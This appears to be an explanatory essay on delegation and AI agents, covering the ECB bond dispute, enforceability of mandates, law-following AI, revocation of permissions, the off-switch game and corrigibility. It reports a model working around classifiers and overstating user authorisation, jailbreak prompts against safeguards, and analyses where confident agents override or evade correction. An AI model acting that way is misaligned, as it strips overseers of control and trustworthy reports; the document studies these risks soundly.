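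The German court disagreed on May 5, 2020, by seven votes to one (Freshfields, *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs*, 2020). It declared both the ECB's decisions and the Court of Justice's approval of them to be outside the EU's powers and not binding in Germany (Klamert, *The Weiss/PSPP story*, 2021). Its main complaint was that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the program's side effects, such as losses to savers, against the aim of raising inflation.

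#### Why the court couldn't compel the bank

The ECB is an EU institution, and a German court has no power to give it orders. European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* reports that, three days after the German judgment, the Court of Justice restated that it alone can rule that an EU institution has broken EU law.

The German court therefore directed its judgment at German institutions. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German government and parliament had violated the complainants' rights by failing to challenge the ECB. The court also told Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to stop taking part in the purchases after three months unless the ECB showed that the program was proportionate. The threat to withdraw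 the Bundesbank's cooperation was serious because it is the largest of the national central banks, but it did not give the court a way to command the ECB.

#### How the dispute ended

On the day of the judgment, the ECB (2020) said it took note of the ruling and remained committed to its mandate. It continued to buy bonds, and that summer it let the Bundesbank pass some internal ECB documents to the German government and parliament, which examined them and said they were satisfied.

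Some of the complainants asked the court to enforce its judgment. One application asked that the Bundesbank stop buying bonds and gradually sell those it already held (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021). In April 2021 the court dismissed the applications as inadmissible. It added that they would have failed anyway because the government and parliament had assessed the ECB's decisions in detail (Agence Europe, *German Constitutional Court rejects complaint against 'quantitative easing'*, 2021). The European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany over the 2020 judgment, then dropped them in December 2021 after the German government affirmed that EU law takes precedence.

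The ECB provided some documents but did not give up any of its bond purchases. It may have provided the documents out of respect for a national court or to keep the Bundesbank in the program, and the outcome doesn't show which. The ECB believed it was acting within its powers, and the EU's highest court agreed, so it wasn't openly defying its mandate. A principal that can't compel its delegate may therefore also have trouble establishing that the delegate has breached its mandate.

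### Formal and real authority

The German parliament had a right to judge the ECB's reasoning, but it had to rely on documents that the ECB supplied. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the relevant information.

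In their model, the principal has the right to decide and learns enough to make her own choice with probability E. The delegate learns enough with probability e. If the principal is informed, she chooses. If only the delegate is informed, he makes a proposal and she approves it, because choosing blindly would be worse. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The share of cases that the delegate in effect decides is therefore

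(1 − E)e

If e is 0.9, the results depend on E as follows.

| | Principal informed in 80% of cases | Principal informed in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decides | 80% | 10% |
| Delegate in effect decides | 18% | 81% |
| Nothing happens | 2% | 9% |

The principal has the same formal authority in both columns and can overrule any proposal. But when E falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the delegate's share of decisions rises from 18% to 81%. This shift could happen at the hospital without any change in the mandate. If the supply agent's work became too complicated for the chief pharmacist to follow, she would still sign every large order, but the agent would decide what was in it.

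Losing real authority costs a principal little if the delegate wants what she wants. If a is the probability that the delegate's choice suits her, the share of cases that turn out as she wishes is

E + (1 − E)ea

This share depends more on the delegate's disposition when the principal understands less. If she is informed in 80% of cases, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share from 98% to 89%. If she is informed in only 10%, the same change reduces it from 91% to about 51%.

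A delegate can also gain some influence over its own rules. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that Anthropic lists several Claude models as authors of the document that guides Claude's behavior, and that the models often wrote first drafts of passages. Anthropic's staff invited this help and kept the right to reject it, but the value of that right depends on whether they notice which drafts they should reject.

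### The argument from compulsion

Armies and central banks are about as capable as the people they serve. An AI delegate might one day be far more capable, and there is a fairly simple argument that its mandate could not then be relied on:

1. A mandate restrains a delegate only if someone punishes breaches, a gate makes them impossible, or the delegate accepts the mandate.
2. A far more capable delegate can escape punishment.
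3. Such a delegate can also get past gates.
4. Only its acceptance of the mandate can therefore restrain it.
5. Nobody can yet verify that an AI system accepts its mandate.

A principal therefore can't know whether a mandate will restrain such a delegate, though the delegate may still obey it. Nobody can read a general's mind either, yet some armies have obeyed civilians for generations. The argument also concerns a hypothetical system, since today's agents run on computers that people control.

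#### Restraint by other means

The list of three ways to restrain a delegate may be incomplete, because courts can sometimes cancel the effects of a breach without punishing anyone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that someone tricked into a bad contract by a lawless AI agent should be able to escape it, and that courts could set aside official orders that such an agent issues. A delegate that knows its breach will have no effect has little reason to commit it.

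A mandate for a delegate that no one can compel is best understood as a rule for other people, who can refuse to recognize acts that exceed it. It therefore protects only against acts that need their recognition. A court can cancel a contract that the delegate had no authority to sign, but it can't undo a fatal dose that a nurse has already given on the delegate's order.

A delegate might also have no desire to do anything its mandate forbids. An anesthetist who would be horrified to kill a patient would refrain even if her contract allowed it. Such an AI would be safe even if it had never accepted its mandate, so an unenforceable mandate doesn't guarantee disaster. But the principal would need to verify that the AI had no desire to do what the mandate forbids, which is no easier than verifying that it accepted the mandate.

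#### Punishment by rival AI systems

Kolt lists possible punishments for AI agents, including confiscating their assets, banning them from certain activities, and modifying or destroying them. But he warns that developers and users may not want to build in penalties that could cost them money, that people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and that the threat might not deter an agent whose motives differ from a person's.

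Other AI systems might be able to enforce the mandate instead of people. An AI that is far more capable than any person may be no more capable than other AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues cite proposals to have trusted AI systems monitor untrusted ones, and suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that can't prove it follows the law. Such checks would be a version of Madison's remedy, in which each power has the means to resist the others.

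Some governments have maintained separate forces, such as a presidential guard, to oppose a coup by the regular army. Erica De Bruin found in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018) that coup attempts against such governments failed more often but were not clearly less frequent. Creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year, perhaps because the regular army resented it. By analogy, rival AI systems might be better at defeating a disobedient delegate than at deterring one.

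The enforcers would also have to be willing to enforce the mandate. Hobbes's objection applies here, because a system strong enough to punish the delegate needs something to restrain it. The systems could watch one another, as branches of government do, but this works only if they don't cooperate against their principals. Kolt warns that agents that look different are likely to run on a few underlying models, so their actions could be highly correlated. The enforcers might then share the delegate's flaws.

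#### The delegate's stake in cooperation

A delegate that nobody can punish may still lose something if people stop working with it. Hobbes made a similar point in reply to an imaginary "fool" who thinks it rational to break agreements whenever it pays. He wrote that a man who openly breaks agreements can't expect others to keep him in their society except by mistake, and that he can't survive alone.

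How much this helps depends on how well the delegate could do alone. Suppose it gains c each year by cooperating. If it breaks its mandate, it gains b in that year and d in each later year, when nobody will work with it. If it values each year at δ times the one before, cooperating forever is better when

c/(1 − δ) > b + δd/(1 − δ)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delegate gains 10 a year by cooperating (c) or 50 once by breaking its mandate (b), and that it values each year's gains at 0.9 times the previous year's (δ). Cooperation is then worth 100. If the delegate could gain nothing alone after the breach, breaking the mandate would be worth only 50, so it would do better to cooperate. If it could gain 8 a year alone (d), starting the year after the breach, breaking the mandate would be worth 50 + 72, or 122. The breach becomes the better choice once d exceeds about 5.6.

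An AI agent today presumably has a low d, because it needs people to supply it with electricity, chips and repairs. Greater ability could raise d, and so could giving AI systems control of power stations and factories. A delegate's dependence on people is therefore a reasonable source of restraint for now, but principals could lose it by delegating more.

#### Gates that hold against greater ability

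The claim that a far more capable delegate can get past gates is also too broad. A long random key or the lack of a connection can stop even a very skilled delegate, but the hospital's agent needs some connections to do its job.

A principal who relies on gates must therefore withhold some kinds of work altogether. The argument is strongest when the delegate already controls something vital, such as an army or a national payment system.

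### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to deal with the problem when the agent is built, since developers have much more control over how an AI agent is made than anyone has over the character of a soldier or official. A *law-following AI* would serve its principal loyally but refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when a breach would get its principal into trouble.

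Their main concern is with AI agents in government, where punishment after the event is least effective. They imagine a prisoner who needs a daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. A warden who wants to make an example of him forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the damage occurs before the prisoner's lawyer can help. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him and will probably get compensation, which the state is likely to pay on the warden's behalf. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner can't sue it because it isn't a "person" under the relevant statute. The prison staff aren't liable because the agent deceived them, and the state in this example is immune from lawsuits, so the prisoner has nobody to hold responsible.

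Lawyers disagree about how far liability could restrain AI agents in private hands. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that some participants thought lawsuits would give the companies behind the agents enough incentive to be careful. Skeptics replied that insurers would bear much of the cost, and that insurance against cyberattacks doesn't seem to have improved companies' security. Few participants disputed that liability would deter AI government agents less than human ones.

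The proposal uses Hart's internal point of view without depending on a theory of machine minds. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers can design an agent to act *as if* it accepted the law as a source of obligations, whatever mental states it has, if any. They would also place legal duties directly on the agent. In a critical evaluation, *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation, because the agent would have duties without the full rights of a legal person.

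#### What following the law leaves out

An agent can exceed its mandate without breaking any criminal law. A law-following supply agent would presumably refuse to prescribe without a license, but ordering $25,000 of saline isn't a crime. The hospital's spending cap would restrain the agent only if it were also trained to follow its principal's private rules, or if it treated breaking them as a breach of a legal duty.

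The law can also be unclear or contradictory. In May 2020 a law-following AI at the Bundesbank would have faced conflicting judgments. Germany's highest court had ruled against the bond purchases, the EU's highest court had ruled in their favor, and each claimed the authority to decide. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI systems in a constitutional crisis could follow their best interpretation of the law or stay out of it. Neither option is neutral, because a central bank that stops buying bonds has in effect sided with the German court.

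Developers must also decide how strictly an agent should obey the law. The workshop participants noted that people resent perfect enforcement of even the laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that perfect obedience is probably the wrong standard for many laws. But an agent allowed to break minor laws when it seems reasonable has to judge which laws are minor.

#### Whether anyone can verify acceptance

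O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to test how well an agent follows the law before it gets a powerful government job. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, make the same demand and want the tests to include instructions to break the law. Such tests could screen out many bad agents. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods provide no strong guarantee that an advanced agent will follow the law, and often fail in today's best models.

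Kolt doubts that tests could easily distinguish an agent that accepts the law from one that merely behaves lawfully, because AI systems tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measurement without achieving its purpose. The distinction may not matter much for a weak supply agent whose breaches the hospital can catch and correct. It matters when enforcement stops, because an agent that obeyed only to avoid correction would then have no reason to continue.

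One reply is that principals have never verified that human delegates accept their mandates either, and have managed reasonably well. They managed partly because they spread power among many people, few of whom could do much harm alone. A government that gave the same jobs to copies of one model would need much stronger evidence about that model than it has ever needed about a single officer.

Developers can gather some of this evidence by putting an agent in thousands of simulated situations where it could break its mandate with no apparent risk. A breach would be very informative, but a clean record would be less so, because a capable agent might recognize the simulation or suspect that its testers could still correct it. The testers can't remove that suspicion by making the situation real, since they would have to give up their power over the agent before they knew whether that was safe.

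## Revoking a permission and reversing a capability limit

Principals still have power over today's agents, so they can usually correct a limit that turns out to be wrong. How easily they can correct it depends on the kind of limit. The table gives rough estimates for the hospital, its supply agent and the developer of the agent's model.

| Limit | Who can change it | Tightening it | Loosening it | Relies on the agent's cooperation? |
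|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Anyone who can edit the mandate | Minutes, at almost no cost | Minutes, at almost no cost | Yes |
| Credential, such as a login | Whoever issued it | Minutes, but all work that uses the login stops | Minutes | No, unless the agent has another way in |
| Withheld tool | The hospital's engineers | Minutes to disconnect a tool, and its work stops | Days or weeks, if they have to build a connection | No, unless the agent has another way in |
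| Removed knowledge | The developer, or anyone else with the weights | Days or weeks, with some loss of related knowledge | Often hours or days of further training | No, unless the agent can look it up |
| Skill never trained | The developer, or anyone else with the weights | Months, because the developer has to train a new model | Days to months of training, depending on the skill | No, unless the agent can learn it on the job |

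If a hospital's chief pharmacist deletes the line in an AI agent's instructions that lets it buy antibiotics, the purchases stop only if the agent respects the change. If she cancels its login to the wholesaler's site, the purchases stop regardless, but the agent can no longer order saline and gloves there either. She can't remove the model's knowledge of pharmacology at all, because the hospital doesn't have the model's weights.

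### Ending a person's authority

A principal can end a human delegate's authority at almost any time. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement*, the principal can do so even after agreeing not to, and the change takes effect once the delegate has notice of it. Oxford University Press's *Revision Summary Chapter 8* adds that ending the authority may still breach the contract. A hospital that hired a buyer for two years can therefore forbid him to make any purchases after today, though it may owe him compensation.

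Authority can also end without anyone revoking it if circumstances change so much that the delegate should realize his principal would no longer agree. A buyer who learns that a ward has closed permanently has no authority to keep stocking it, even if nobody has told him to stop.

The main exception is a power that protects the person who holds it. Suppose a borrower gives her lender the power to sell her truck if she stops paying. If she could revoke this power, she could do it just when the lender needed it. The *Restatement* calls this a *power given as security*, and she can't revoke it unless they have agreed otherwise. It ends when she repays the loan. State laws often make the same exception for a power "coupled with an interest", as in Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023). The lender holds the power for his own benefit, so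 he is hardly a delegate in the ordinary sense.

#### People who haven't heard

Revoking a delegate's actual authority doesn't automatically end his apparent authority, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe he still acts for the principal. A 2010 version of the California Code binds the principal to a good-faith deal if the other party didn't actually know of the revocation. If the hospital dismisses its buyer on Monday and he orders $15,000 of gloves on Tuesday from a wholesaler that hasn't heard about the dismissal, the hospital will probably have to pay.

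So the hospital has to tell its wholesalers as well as the buyer. If the buyer is a software agent, revoking its credential can do both, provided the wholesaler checks with every order that the credential is still valid. If the wholesaler checks only once a day, the agent may be able to keep buying until the next check.

Minnesota's statute on powers of attorney makes it fairly safe for outsiders to act on a revocation. A written revocation that appears to bear the principal's signature is presumed valid, and anyone who receives it may rely on it and turn the delegate away. A forged revocation could therefore stop a legitimate delegate, but wrongly stopping a delegate for a few days usually does less harm than letting one continue without authority.

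#### Suspended licenses

A medical board can suspend a surgeon's license, and hospitals that check their lists of privileges will then keep him out of their operating rooms. But he keeps his skill, and could still operate in a clinic that doesn't check or in a country where nobody has heard of his case.

This also helps when the board makes a mistake. If it clears the surgeon after a month, he can return to work almost as skilled as before. If boards punished surgeons by erasing their skill, a wrongful decision would take years of training to reverse, and boards would presumably hesitate to act on incomplete evidence.

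### One model with two sets of safeguards

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have "identical model weights" according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is available to the public, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that only vetted partners can use it.

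Since the weights are the same, the difference must come from what surrounds the model. Much of it comes from *classifiers*, AI-based filters on requests and answers. Anthropic can therefore presumably give a customer the looser version, or take it away, without retraining the model. It can also adjust the classifiers over time. Fable 5.1's classifiers block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch in June.

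#### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 had been available for three days when Anthropic suspended it. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to keep Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

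According to Anthropic, the government ordered the suspension after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. With these prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order was not a response to the model exceeding its own permissions. Anthropic complied but disagreed with the order, because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. This account comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), which says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

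Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m. Restoring access took much longer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access resumed the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often.

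A hospital whose supply agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost the agent on a Friday night, though neither had done anything wrong. Anthropic's other models still worked, so the hospital could have switched to one of them if it had already tested the agent's mandate on that model.

### Weights that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the weights were on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power, because anyone can download a copy and run it without contacting the developer. Deleting the original file doesn't affect the copies.

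The developer can change the license to forbid some uses, but the new terms are only a rule, and the developer may not know who has a copy. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. People who run their own copies can leave out any classifiers and fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Only limits in the weights themselves stay with every copy, and further training can weaken or undo those too, as happened in the relearning experiments.

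Published weights also protect users from sudden revocation. If the hospital ran its agent on its own copy of a model, no company or government could switch it off remotely. But nobody could recall the weights if someone discovered a dangerous ability a year after publication, so the developer has to settle most of its doubts before it publishes. If a thief steals the weights of a secret model, the developer can't recall those either, and it gets no chance to settle its doubts first.

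### Widening a permission by mistake

A principal can loosen a permission as quickly as it can tighten one. Suppose the wards are running out of antibiotics on a Friday evening, and the chief pharmacist raises the agent's spending cap from $20,000 to $200,000 so that it can buy whatever it finds. If the pharmacist then forgets to lower the cap, the agent keeps the higher limit for months without anyone having decided that it should.

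An impostor can do the same thing on purpose. If the hospital allows changes to the mandate by email, someone who takes over the pharmacist's account can authorize the agent to buy from a fake wholesaler. The impostor may not need the account if the agent believes a message claiming the pharmacist has approved the purchase. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than another recent model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's monitoring also caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what its user had authorized. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

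The hospital can reduce both risks by making permissions harder to widen than to narrow. It could let any pharmacist pause the agent, but require two people and a code that isn't sent by email to raise the cap. A higher cap could expire after 48 hours. These rules would slow the hospital down in a real emergency, so it would have to estimate how often one will happen.

This problem affects removed knowledge much less, because neither a hurried pharmacist nor someone who has stolen her password can restore it with a one-sentence instruction.

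### The off-switch game

A written revocation works only if the delegate accepts it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when an AI system would have a reason to do so. In the paper's model, a robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person in charge to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't certain what that is.

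Suppose the hospital's agent is considering a large purchase of a substitute antibiotic. The purchase is worth +10 to the hospital with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the chief pharmacist knows which. The agent's choices are then worth, on average:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Deferring to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- Switching itself off: 0

Deferring is better by 4, because she would block the purchase in the 40% of cases where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always makes the right choice, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad.

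An agent that is certain the purchase is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring, since acting and deferring are both worth 10. The advantage of deferring shrinks gradually as the agent becomes more confident. At 99% certainty, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9.

#### When the person makes mistakes

The pharmacist will sometimes be wrong. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the purchase is good or bad, and the agent thinks the purchase is good with probability p, then deferring is worth

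10(p − e)

and acting at once is worth

10(2p − 1)

When p is at least one half, deferring is better only if e is less than 1 − p, so the agent has a reason to defer only while the pharmacist is less likely to be wrong than it is. If p is 0.6, the agent should defer to her unless she is wrong at least 40% of the time, but if p is 0.99, it should override her even if she is wrong only 2% of the time. The game therefore gives the weakest protection against very capable or merely very confident delegates, which are the ones principals would find hardest to stop.

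Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake, but reach a similar conclusion. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler a way to switch it off, because a toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly.

The toddler's car is right not to defer, so obedience can be the worse choice. In later work described in *The Veto Variable* (2026), some of the same researchers found that a robot that understands an imperfect person's preferences well can serve her better than one that follows her orders literally. But a robot that understands them badly might be just as confident.

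Even a pharmacist who never errs might be misunderstood. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. Rob would therefore do better to book without asking if there were more than about a 1.2% chance of misreading her answer, whether it was yes or no.

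Neth also argues that an AI might choose not to learn what people prefer. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows such a theory can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it.

#### When the delegate knows things the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a case where she doesn't. A user asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

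| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5, because the computer crashes |
| **New system** | −1, because the code fails harmlessly | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should always refuse, because she can't tell whether the code would crash her computer. The average result is then +1. It rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one. So even an assistant whose goals exactly match those of a perfectly rational user can have a reason to act without asking her.

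The assistant could safely leave every decision to the person if it could tell her everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues found that partial remedies, such as giving her more information, sometimes make the assistant defer less.

#### When the delegate's model is wrong

The argument for deferring also depends on the agent having a roughly correct idea of what might be good or bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a robot whose designers made an error in how it represents people's preferences, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus. The robot draws the wrong conclusions from what people do, and more evidence doesn't correct them. Similarly, if the supply agent's designers never allowed for the possibility that a substitute antibiotic could harm anyone, the agent would be wrongly certain that substitutes are harmless and would see no point in asking.

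Designers can't solve this by making an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an overconfident agent is hard to correct, but an underconfident one achieves little. They point out that in their game the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

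It is unclear how much this applies to today's language models. Neth notes that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to maximizing expected value, so the game is better evidence about incentives than about what a particular model will do.

### Corrigibility

In the off-switch game, the agent accepts correction because it expects the person to know better. Some researchers want an agent to accept correction even when it thinks the person is wrong, as military officers accept a president's "right to be wrong". These researchers call this disposition *corrigibility*.

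*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) paraphrases an influential 2015 definition of a corrigible agent. Such an agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, and has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop anyone else from pressing it. Any agents it builds must also respect shutdown commands. Until someone presses the button, the agent does its job normally.

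These conditions are hard to meet together. Suppose the supply agent expects 10 points for finishing its work, and its designers compensate it with points if someone presses its shutdown button. If the compensation is 9 points, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is 11, a reason to get someone to press it. Exactly 10 would make it indifferent, but the number of points it expects from its work keeps changing. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

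*Core Safety Values* proposes ranking an agent's goals so that no amount of success at its task can outweigh obeying a shutdown command. Ordinary training usually combines all the goals into one score, so enough success at the task might make up for ignoring a shutdown command.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes an agent that chooses the action it estimates would bring the most reward if it could block any change to its goals without giving up any reward. Every estimate already assumes that the agent's goals won't change, so blocking a change doesn't raise an action's score. The agent also considers each choice separately, so it has no reason to prepare to resist later. This method produced corrigible behavior in simple simulated worlds and in language models that Hudson instructed to reason this way, but instructing a model is a much weaker test than training one.

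*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training models with corrigibility as their only goal, partly through practice with simulated principals. The paper is a research proposal, so it doesn't show that such training would work.

Written revocations would be much more dependable with a corrigible agent. But the agent would also accept changes from anyone who controlled the channel for making them, including the impostor with the pharmacist's email account. Hudson's definition covers only changes that arrive through designated channels, so the hospital would still have to protect those channels and decide who may use them.

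### Choosing between lasting and revocable limits

A lasting limit costs the principal something if it later wants the act that it ruled out. A revocable limit costs something if it fails, either because the delegate ignores it or because someone loosens it by mistake. Suppose w is the chance that the principal will want the act, B is what the act would then be worth, r is the chance that a revocable limit fails, and H is the harm if it does. Leaving aside the cost of setting up each limit, the lasting one is better when

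wB < rH

A hospital will never want its supply agent to design a dangerous virus, so w is practically zero and the hospital loses very little from a lasting limit. The developer can remove that knowledge from the model or, better, never train the model on it.

Prescribing is different, because the hospital might one day want the agent to renew routine prescriptions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance it will want this and that the renewals would be worth $200,000. A lasting limit then has an expected cost of $60,000. If a written ban has a 2% chance of failing and a failure would cost $5 million, the ban has an expected cost of $100,000, so the lasting limit is better. But if the hospital also withholds write access to prescriptions, and this cuts the chance of failure to 0.2%, the expected cost falls to $10,000, and the hospital can restore the access later.

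Withholding a tool suits a principal that doubts its delegate and is unsure what it will need the delegate to do. It prevents harm only when the harmful act requires the tool. An agent that advises doctors could recommend a fatal dose without write access to any system, so its principal has to choose between an adviser that knows less and one it trusts to be careful.

Security teams and criminals both want help finding software flaws. Removing this skill from a model would hurt the security teams too, so Anthropic keeps it in the weights and varies the safeguards by customer. Anthropic can quickly correct a bad decision about a customer, but only after someone notices it, and an afternoon of misuse may be enough to do lasting damage.
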